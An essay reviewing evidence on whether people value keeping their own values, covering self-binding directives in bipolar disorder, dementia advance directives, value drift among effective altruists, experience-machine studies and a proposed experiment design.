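People who expect their values to last have little reason to protect them, so it is more useful to look at people who know they may later want something different. Such a person can try to stop her values from changing, for example by avoiding anyone who might influence her. She can also let her values change but limit her ability to act on the new ones, as Parfit's Russian did when he signed away his land. This is called self-binding. It protects the things she cares about now, but doesn't prevent her values from changing.

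### Binding oneself before an episode of illness

Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania and depression, and most people recover between them. During a severe episode, someone may refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians in advance to overrule this refusal. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had sailed past the Sirens.

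*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of 20,134 people in 2017. The survey included a question on whether it was a good idea for a person to state that they wanted their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent said this was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

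The researchers then examined the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of this group, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been detained under the Mental Health Act. Of the 463 who supported self-binding, 89 per cent said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time (13 per cent), or benefits such as greater autonomy (8 per cent). *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023), a review of 50 articles, found that academic writers do give autonomy as a reason for these directives.

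These people want their present wishes to prevail over their later ones, but few seem to have been worried that their values would change. Gergel and colleagues mention proposals to justify self-binding on the grounds that a person's long-term values should take priority over those they hold when ill. Most respondents assumed instead that a directive should take effect once the illness had damaged their ability to make decisions. A manic father who gives away his savings may love his children as much as ever but be unable to see that they will need the money.

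Some answers come closer to describing a change of values. One respondent, who wanted to die only when depressed, wrote "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". But an episode of illness ends, and the person who signed the directive usually recovers and lives with the consequences. Another respondent said that after episodes they were extremely grateful not to have acted on suicidal plans. Ordinary changes in values don't end like this. If a woman's politics shift during her forties, she will not go back to her old opinions and be grateful to the people who held her to them.

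Of the 65 people who opposed self-binding, about half raised practical problems, and 40 per cent said their thinking could still be valid when they were ill. One of them enjoyed being manic and felt it moved their life on in important ways. Another thought a plan was a good idea but worried that they might change their mind while well and still be held to the old document.

The survey probably overstates how many people would bind themselves. Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list, including carers, completed it, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. According to an earlier report on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 per cent had not done so. People who had experienced compulsory treatment, and those who trusted mental health services, were more interested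 in self-binding. We would expect this whatever their motive, because people who bind themselves need to know what they are guarding against and to trust those who will carry out the plan.

### Whose wishes should count in dementia

People with dementia do not return to their earlier selves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems thoroughly happy. She enjoys peanut butter sandwiches and opens her mystery novels at random pages. Dworkin imagines that years earlier she signed an advance directive, a document stating that if she developed dementia, she should not be treated for any other serious illness. In Bae's version of the story, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Margo signed because she thought dementia would take away capacities, such as self-awareness, that she considered essential to a worthwhile life.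 If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

Dworkin argues that Margo's directive should be followed. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good. Margo still has experiential interests, and they favour treatment. But he thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her earlier opinions on that subject should prevail.

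Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that people may sign such documents with a mistaken idea of what dementia will be like, and that it is hard to justify letting a contented woman die for the sake of beliefs that no longer mean anything to her. She also doubted that everyone cares about giving their life an overall shape. In her view, many people take life a day at a time and try to adjust to changes as they come. If she is right, many people would have less reason to want their present values to govern their old age.

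Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed with Dworkin on a different point in "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999). She argued that some people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they can no longer remember their lives or plan how to get what they value. A patient may care about being useful to others but need a nurse to find him a way to help. Jaworska thought his present wishes deserve respect because they express values he holds now, whereas Dworkin would have treated them mainly as evidence of what he enjoys.

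In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, the philosopher Emily Walsh objects to Dworkin by treating dementia as what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that we can't properly imagine beforehand. Walsh notes that most philosophers favour the wishes a patient had at the onset of the disease, while clinicians tend to favour those the patient expresses later. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, answers that we have good reasons to honour many directives even if dementia transforms people. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds may not need to know what dementia feels like to decide that she never wants a transfusion.

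All these writers are asking what doctors should do, not what patients want. Margo's directive is also a poor test of whether she values keeping her values, because she expects to lose them and doesn't try to prevent it. She wants doctors to follow those values after she no longer holds them, much as someone who writes a will wants her family to carry out her wishes after she dies.

*Capacity and Medical Decision-Making in First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (Toomey 2024) describes an experiment in which Toomey and his colleagues asked Americans to imagine a person who had expressed one treatment preference while mentally competent and the opposite preference after severe cognitive decline. People were more likely to insist on following the earlier preference when they imagined their own decline than when they imagined someone else's. They were also more likely to say that another person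 with dementia was still that person's true self than to say the same of themselves, and those who said so were more inclined to follow the patient's current wishes. Reynolds notes that the sample was not representative of Americans.

This pattern could reflect a special protectiveness towards one's own present outlook, or participants may have been trying to follow the person's real wishes in every case. They knew their own current wishes directly, but for a friend or a stranger they had to guess which of two conflicting wishes was authentic. The earlier wish was also the one made while the person was competent, so we can't tell from this experiment how willing people would be to bind a later self who had different values but was fully competent.

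### Value drift among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do as much good as they can, and give money or choose careers accordingly. They often discuss "value drift" and worry about healthy people whose priorities change in ordinary ways.

Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, looked at what happened to 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. He sorted them into two groups by how large a part altruism played in their lives, using donations of 50 and 10 per cent of income as rough labels. After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the more committed group and 8 of the 22 in the less committed group were still at about the same level. So 44 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second had drifted, although Savoie gives the rates as roughly 30 and 60 per cent. Most of those he talked to had been very confident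 that they would stay altruistic, as we would expect from research on the end-of-history illusion.

Later estimates of the loss are lower. A reader who commented on Savoie's post estimated that about three quarters of the 17 founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. That is a loss of about 4 per cent a year, compared with 15 per cent in Savoie's sample. Two years after that, the proportion had barely changed, though readers disagreed about one or two people. Founders are presumably more dedicated than most members. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, warns that comparing such samples can be misleading because their members were involved to very different degrees.

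None of these figures measures values directly. A woman who halves her donations after having twins may care about the poor as much as before. Meissner (2018), in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, calls such a change "lifestyle drift" and uses "value drift" only for changes in a person's values or motivation.

Marisa Jurczyk interviewed 18 effective altruists for her undergraduate thesis. Three felt they had drifted away from the movement's values. One blamed conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and moving away from a city with an active group. Nine thought they were unlikely to drift in future, while two put their own risk close to the average. Jurczyk had asked participants to refer her to people who had left, but only two of the people they referred agreed to an interview, and both were still heavily involved. Her sample therefore leaves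 out people who had left the movement, who would know most about losing these values.

Savoie recommends putting money into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can normally go only to charity. Then someone who becomes less altruistic can't spend it on "a fancier wedding or a bigger house". The fund works like the trust in the earlier example of the donor. Savoie also suggests automatic monthly donations and gaining experience that is useful mainly in altruistic jobs.

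Other precautions are meant to preserve the values themselves. Jurczyk suggests spending time with people who want to do good and taking an active part in projects, since 15 of her participants said losing touch with the community could make them stop being effective altruists. But her stated reason for avoiding drift is that people who lose their altruistic values may do less good. Meissner likewise defines both kinds of drift as changes that lead you to "lose most of the expected altruistic value of your life".

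His definition covers both a man who stops caring about others and a man who still cares but can no longer do much about it. The two changes are equally bad for the people these men would have helped. If Meissner mainly wanted to keep his values for their own sake, we would expect him to treat the two cases very differently, because only the first man has lost any values. Effective altruists also show little anxiety about becoming more altruistic, although that is a change of values too. Savoie doesn't count switching from one good cause to another as drift.

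At least one member has written that losing his values would be like a series of small deaths, but this is not the usual reason for the precautions. Some members may also want to keep their values because they think them correct. Jurczyk assumes in her research that it is better for people to remain aligned with effective altruism, but says she is highly uncertain about this and others should be too. She wants people to avoid changes for the worse and welcome changes for the better, but thinks it is hard for the person changing to tell which is which.

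People outside effective altruism may guard their values for different reasons. Effective altruists joined a movement concerned with results, so it isn't surprising that they discuss their own values in those terms. Someone who has never calculated her impact might be more upset by the thought of no longer caring about others, yet have no interest in a donor-advised fund.

### Avoiding the other side's arguments

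A person who wanted to keep her values might avoid hearing the case against them. In an experiment reported in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017), people seemed to accept a smaller possible prize to do this. The researchers asked 202 Americans whether they supported same-sex marriage and entered them in a prize draw. Participants could read eight statements against their own view for a chance to win $10, or eight statements supporting it for a chance to win $7. Sixty-three per cent chose to read statements supporting their own view, including 64 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage and 61 per cent of opponents. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 245 people, 62 per cent made that choice.

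Participants gave up very little. Nobody told them the odds of winning, but if there was one prize for all 202 of them, a chance at another three dollars was worth about one and a half cents. The study also offered no neutral reading material, so we can't tell whether people were avoiding the other side or just preferred to read their own.

Other studies in the same paper suggest that it was some of each. On a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested), participants rated their interest in hearing from various people. People who believed in human-caused climate change gave an average of 43 for hearing from others who believed in it and −3, close to indifference, for hearing from those who didn't. Donald Trump's supporters gave 65 for each other and 20 for his opponents, while his opponents gave −29 for his supporters. In Canada, voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party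 were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from Conservatives, but Conservatives were about as interested as undecided voters in hearing from New Democrats.

Frimer and colleagues also investigated people's reasons by asking 236 Americans how interested they were in hearing someone explain his or her views on same-sex marriage. Some imagined a speaker who agreed with them, and others imagined one who disagreed. They were also asked whether listening would make them angry or happy, take a lot of effort, and cause a fight or damage their relationship with the speaker. People expected a worse experience with an opponent, and this statistically explained some of their lower interest in listening to one.

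None of the questions was about fear of being persuaded. The closest were in a separate group about disloyalty, including whether listening would "make me look like I doubt my beliefs". The researchers dropped this group because people's answers to its four questions weren't very consistent with each other, and because they came to regard it as marginal to the paper. Even the question about looking doubtful is about appearances, and someone can worry about seeming to doubt his beliefs when he is in no danger of changing them. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether people avoid opposing views in order to keep their values.

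One of the paper's follow-up studies suggests that much of the effect has nothing to do with values. People also preferred to hear from those who shared their taste in soft drinks (Coke or Pepsi) or airline seats (aisle or window). Hardly anyone can be worried about losing preferences like these. People probably just find it more pleasant to listen to those who agree with them. And even if the statements had changed someone's mind about same-sex marriage, they might have changed only her beliefs about its effects on children, not how much she cared about children.

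### Entering experiences that change people

There is little evidence that people guard their values, and they often freely choose experiences that are likely to change them, such as going to university, emigrating, joining a church, having children or making friends with people unlike themselves. The drift among Savoie's contacts seems mostly to have been unforced. Many of them had left university for work, moved to a new city, married or started a family.

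Few people appear to consider how these choices will affect their values. A student may spend months comparing universities' courses, rents and nightlife without ever asking how each place would change what she cares about. If people generally cared a lot about keeping their values, we might expect them to ask this question more often, just as people who value their health ask about a medicine's side effects.

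But people may not foresee the change, and even if they do, they may accept it for the sake of what comes with it. Suppose that a nurse is considering a job abroad that is worth $30,000 to her, after she has allowed for homesickness and everything else except a change in her values. Write B for this benefit, p for the probability she gives to such a change, and c for how much she would mind it, in dollars. If she is consistent, she will go when

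B > pc,

so if she goes, we learn only that c is less than B/p. If she thinks there is a one in fifty chance that life abroad will change what she cares about most, c could be anything up to $1.5 million. If she thought the chance was one in three, going would show that c was below $90,000. People who underestimate how much they will change may therefore set out cheerfully towards a change they would pay a great deal to avoid.

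This defence works less well where people can foresee how their values will change. The nurse may have cousins who emigrated ten years ago and now find the family's customs quaint. A young man who enters a monastery knows that the monks intend to change what he loves, and he has usually had a long time to think about it. An adult who converts to a religion may know this too. These people want the change, or at least knowingly accept it. They may still place some value on keeping their values for its own sake, but if they do, something else matters more to them. Converts often believe that the new values are true, and a person who wants to correct a mistake may feel no loyalty to it.

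Some people avoid experiences that might change their values. A devout student may choose a religious college because she has seen friends lose their faith at a secular one. She may be protecting her faith because she believes it is right, or because she thinks her salvation depends on it. In either case, she is thinking ahead about her values because she is worried about losing them, so if other people don't, it may be partly because they aren't very worried. Even effective altruists, who do worry about value drift, limit what they will do to prevent it. Savoie lists marriage and children among its causes, but his advice is about savings and careers, and he doesn't recommend staying single.

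People may also accept these changes because they are gradual. In an online working note, Brewer expects her future values to be better than her present ones, but isn't sure she would adopt them immediately if she could. She thinks slow change is generally safer, and she distinguishes believing that changes in values are usually good from trusting a particular process to produce a good one. She also acknowledges that her unease might just be a bad intuition.

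Slow change gives a person time to notice that something is going wrong and turn back. The nurse could fly home after a year if she disliked what she was becoming, but the wand offers no such chance. Anyone unsure whether the new values will be better therefore has a good reason to prefer slow change. That is not much of a reason for someone who minds losing her present values as such, because after twenty years abroad she may have lost as many of them as the wand would have taken. She might even have more to fear from slow change, because she would judge each small step by values that had already shifted, and could approve every step toward a life she would have refused at the start.

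## How to tell attachment to one's values from other reasons for refusing change

Someone who dislikes the thought of her values changing, slowly or overnight, may have any of several reasons, and most of the studies so far can't tell them apart. Suppose a woman refuses a treatment that would replace her concern for honesty with some other concern. She may value keeping her values for its own sake. But she may instead:

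- expect to tell lies that hurt people
- be confident that honesty is the right thing to care about
- fear that the woman who left the clinic would be somebody else
- prefer her present values merely because they are the present ones
- distrust the treatment
- worry about what her friends will think.

We can try to separate these reasons by changing the offer. Somebody could guarantee, as the donor's trust did, that everything her honesty would have achieved happens anyway. The change could be one she already considers an improvement, for example if she thinks she ought to care about animals but doesn't yet. Or it could come from a year of reading and argument instead of a drug. The table shows how we'd expect someone with only one of the reasons to respond.

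| Reason for reluctance | Guaranteed outcomes | Improvement by her own lights | Reflection instead of a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects on the world | No longer objects | Welcomes the change if she expects it to do good | No difference if the result is the same |
| Confidence that her values are right | Still objects | Welcomes the change | Objects less, since good arguments may correct her |
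| Fear of ceasing to exist | Still objects | Objects if the change is large, though perhaps less | Objects less if she thinks she would survive a gradual change |
| Status quo bias | Still objects | Objects unless the gain is large enough | Still objects |
| Distrust of the means | Still objects | Still objects | No longer objects |
| Concern for what others will think | Objects unless the guarantee covers her reputation | Depends on whether others see an improvement | Objects less if others respect a considered change of mind |
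| Valuing the keeping of her values for its own sake | Still objects | Feels some loss but may accept | Still feels some loss |

Fear of ceasing to exist is fairly easy to rule out, because hardly anyone would expect to die from replacing one value with another while keeping their memories, friendships and other values. Status quo bias is much harder to rule out, because its predictions are almost the same as those in the bottom row.

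### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006), unlike Nebel, call a preference for the present state of affairs "status quo bias" only if it is irrational. One of their examples is a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60 per cent chose the service they already had and 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that so many people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

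The reversal test is for people who think it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence. We ask them whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is best, since most quantities could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes do this. For example, evolution has probably produced a good ratio of heart size to body size, and making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit but would mean altering clothes and buildings. A change may also be too risky, or so large that it would turn someone into a different person.

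Suppose the honest woman would refuse to care either slightly more or slightly less about honesty, compared with kindness. If people act on their values, it is no coincidence that the weight she now gives honesty comes out best by her own standard. She judges behaviour by her present values, so she rates most highly the behaviour of someone who gives honesty the same weight as she does. This would be true whatever weight she gave it. The explanation works only for values.

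But this is the instrumental argument again, so it fails once somebody has guaranteed the outcomes. It also won't satisfy a woman who believes there is a correct weight and wants to have it, because she would have to suppose her upbringing gave her exactly that weight. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and that they overlooked one way to meet its challenge.

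Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that people receive a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

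Suppose an illness dulls a woman's concern for strangers, and a treatment restores it to its old level. Because the treatment is permanent, she will care about strangers more than she ever has once the illness clears up. If she lets this happen, but would have refused the same increase from a clinic a year earlier, she probably dislikes the intervention rather than the increase. If she asks her doctor to return her to her old level of concern, she seems to be attached to that level.

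Even so, the tests can't fully separate attachment from bias. Bostrom and Ord describe another experiment, in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate and could then swap it for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case they made no mistake. Someone who values keeping her values for its own sake may likewise be making no mistake. If she were only biased, misjudging how good the alternatives were, we would expect her reluctance to fade once she noticed the error.

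### Reversing the experience machine

Philosophers have had a similar problem interpreting a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Many philosophers take this as evidence that people value living in contact with reality, but people might refuse just because they want to keep the life they have.

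Felipe De Brigard (2010) therefore reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mistake, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. When they were told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent wanted to return to it. When they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, only 13 per cent did, and when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. But he had only about 24 students for each story, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 30 and 70 per cent. In a later chapter, De Brigard (2025, *Reality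 Doesn't Matter*) mentions risk aversion as another possible influence.

In De Brigard's story, the machine is the status quo, so any status quo bias favours staying in it. Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) tries to remove bias towards either option with a story about a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will forget having chosen. Of about 80 students in New Zealand, 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16 per cent of 79 students said they would plug into Nozick's original machine.

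Status quo bias does not explain all of this difference. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) rounds the gap to 40 percentage points and attributes 12 points to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions.

Basil Smith has objected that even the part due to the status quo may not be a bias, because people who leave their present life lose particular things they value, such as their friends. An earlier story, which Weijers (2013) calls the Trip to Reality in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this. You leave the machine and find that nearly all your friends and family are either in machines themselves or don't exist, and that your real father isn't the man you know as Dad. If you go back, it may be because you want to be with Dad.

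Weijers's later results fit Smith's explanation well. He asked 140 Americans about a machine much like Nozick's, and 42 per cent said they should accept a place in it. He then asked another 101 to imagine that their friends and families had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent said they should accept. Much of people's apparent attachment to their present lives therefore seems to be attachment to the people in them. Someone who refuses to give up her values could similarly be protecting friendships that depend on them.

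Unlike these experiments, Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally pleasant. He rewrote Boris's story so that half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in each life, and stated that Boris would live just as long and be just as happy whichever he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90 per cent) said Boris should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

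The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* seems too harsh in calling this result badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. If people had been indifferent, we would also expect a roughly even split. But a forced choice between otherwise equal options shows only which life people prefer, not how much they would give up for it.

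Rowland offers a related explanation of De Brigard's figures. Far more people preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, which makes sense if people value reality for its own sake but value pleasure more. Religious converts could likewise mind losing some of their old values even though they converted.

### Learning that your values are new

In a matching story about values, a clinic writes to tell you that a treatment you had last year changed what you care about. Before the treatment, you cared a great deal about beauty and very little about honesty. The treatment gave you your present concern for honesty and altered your memories so that you seem always to have had it. The clinic can painlessly restore your old values tomorrow. Whichever you choose, you will be equally happy, your friends will like you just as much, and nobody will be better or worse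 off.

If you decide to stay as you are, you may be attached to your present values, biased towards the status quo, or convinced that honesty matters more than beauty. If you ask the clinic to change you back, you are not attached to your present values. You may want the ones that came from your own upbringing and choices, which is closer to Cohen's attachment to things with a history, or you may resent what the clinic did to you. If you don't much mind either way, that would count against the assumption that everyone wants to keep their values.

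Weijers could remove the status quo and still test whether people value reality, because the two are different things. That method doesn't work here, because wanting to keep one's present values is already a preference about the present state. If someone had cared about honesty and beauty in alternate years all their life and now had to settle on one, there would be no status quo, but neither set of values would be more their own than the other, so the choice couldn't measure their attachment to their own values. A better approach is to compare people's attachment to their values with their attachment to other things they have, such as their taste in music. If they are just as reluctant to exchange one good taste for another, they may have a general dislike of change and no special attachment to their values.

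### How a change comes about

Many people would object to the clinic's treatment whatever they thought of the result. Suppose two women come to love jazz. One has friends who play it, and by listening with them for years she learns to hear what they hear. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Though the two may end up with exactly the same love of jazz, most of us would call only the first change legitimate.

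It is hard to say which ways of changing a person's values are objectionable. Antidepressants can alter what a person cares about, yet few people think that a depressed woman does wrong to take them, so acting directly on the brain does not seem to be enough to make a change objectionable. Her consent does not settle the question either, because she may agree to take a medicine without knowing that it could change her values. Consent can also lead to a result that the person never agreed to. If Gandhi took a pill that made him one per cent more like a murderer, in return for a million dollars that he could spend on saving lives, he would be slightly more willing to take the next one.

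A woman who wants to have the right values has reason to avoid a cult that would manipulate her into adopting new ones. But she might still object if somebody proved that the cult had given her exactly the values she would have reached by thinking. People generally don't want others to manipulate them, even for their own good, so she could object to the manipulation without being attached to her old values.

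The method of change may matter more to people than the change itself. Specker and colleagues found far more resistance to a pill that increases empathy than to a video game with the same effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent, though the pill also left people in touch with the real world.

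Some people may value their values because they reached them through their own thinking. Such a person would hate to lose her concern for honesty to a drug, but if an argument changed her mind, she would feel she had lost nothing important. She cares for its own sake about how her values are formed, but not about whether she keeps them.

### A direct test

There may be no published experiment that tests whether people would mind a change in their fundamental values while holding everything else fixed. Such an experiment could use contrastive vignettes, as *Public Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Fitz, Nadler and colleagues, 2013) did. Each participant reads one version of a story without knowing that there are others, and the researchers compare answers between the groups that read different versions.

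Participants would first rate a list of values by how much they care about each and how worthwhile it is to care about. The story would then replace a value they care about deeply with one they consider just as worthwhile. In all versions, the change is safe, their friendships and memories survive it, and nobody thinks less of them. The groups would differ as follows:

1. A drug makes the change, and the story doesn't say what will happen to the people and causes the old value served.
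2. A drug makes the change, and all of them do just as well as before.
3. The outcomes are the same as in the second version, but the change would come from a year of reading and discussion. (A reliable forecaster has told them where it would lead.)
4. The third version again, except that the reading is already under way and the change will happen unless they sign a form to stop it.
5. The third version again, but with a taste in music in place of a value.

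The researchers could record how many people refuse and, in all groups but the fourth, the smallest payment the rest would accept. Suppose the median price is $50,000 in the first group, $20,000 in the second, $6,000 in the third and $1,000 in the fifth. If people's reasons simply add up, $30,000 of the first group's price is for effects on the world, $14,000 is for avoiding the drug and $1,000 is for changing anything about themselves. The remaining $5,000 could reflect how much they value keeping their values for its own sake.

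If people in the third group mostly refused, or demanded much more than those in the fifth, and if most people in the fourth group signed the form, it would be hard to explain the third group's reluctance except by attachment to their values. Signing would show that people in the fourth group were not just avoiding a decision. If the third and fifth groups gave similar answers, that would be strong evidence against the assumption that people value keeping their values for its own sake. A group that made the same choice for a stranger would also be useful. A woman who thinks honesty is more important than she admitted should want the stranger to stay honest too, whereas attachment to her own values gives her no reason to care whether the stranger does.

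Money may be a poor measure for some values. An honest woman could think it corrupt to sell her honesty at any price, and her refusal would then come from her honesty rather than from attachment to it. Offering the payment to a charity of her choice might help, though perhaps not much. Researchers would also need about 270 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference in refusal rates, the size of Weijers's status quo effect.

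### Imagined choices and real ones

Participants may also not believe the scenario they are given. Weijers found that 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's experience machine ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told them to set such things aside. People would probably find it at least as hard to believe that losing their concern for honesty would hurt nobody, and their doubts would look like attachment to that value. Researchers could ask participants what they thought would happen and separately analyse the answers of those who believed that nobody would be hurt.

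Smith objects that people who imagine such a choice don't have the feelings they would have if they faced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they may judge better without those feelings. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether reality is good for people, but it is much less helpful for finding out what people care about, since someone's feelings when she is about to lose a value may be the best evidence of whether she wants to keep it.

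The Encyclopedia similarly answers Smith's complaint about samples by saying that philosophers can challenge an intuition without knowing what all of humanity thinks. But a claim about what people in general want needs evidence about people in general. De Brigard and Weijers first tested students at English-speaking universities, and most studies of identity and moral enhancement also used American or European participants. In a community where people see their values as belonging to their family or religion, they might fear letting others down much more than changing, or might not separate the two.

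Researchers may be able to avoid the hypothetical questions by studying small changes in people's real values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a large language model temporarily shifts people's priorities from values that concern others to values that concern themselves. It also cites a 30-minute exercise whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later. These studies examine whether values change, not whether people mind. But a researcher could show participants their answers from before and after, explain what caused the difference, and count how many stay another half an hour for a second exercise that would restore their old priorities. The participants would be in much the same position as the clinic's patient, though with far less at stake.
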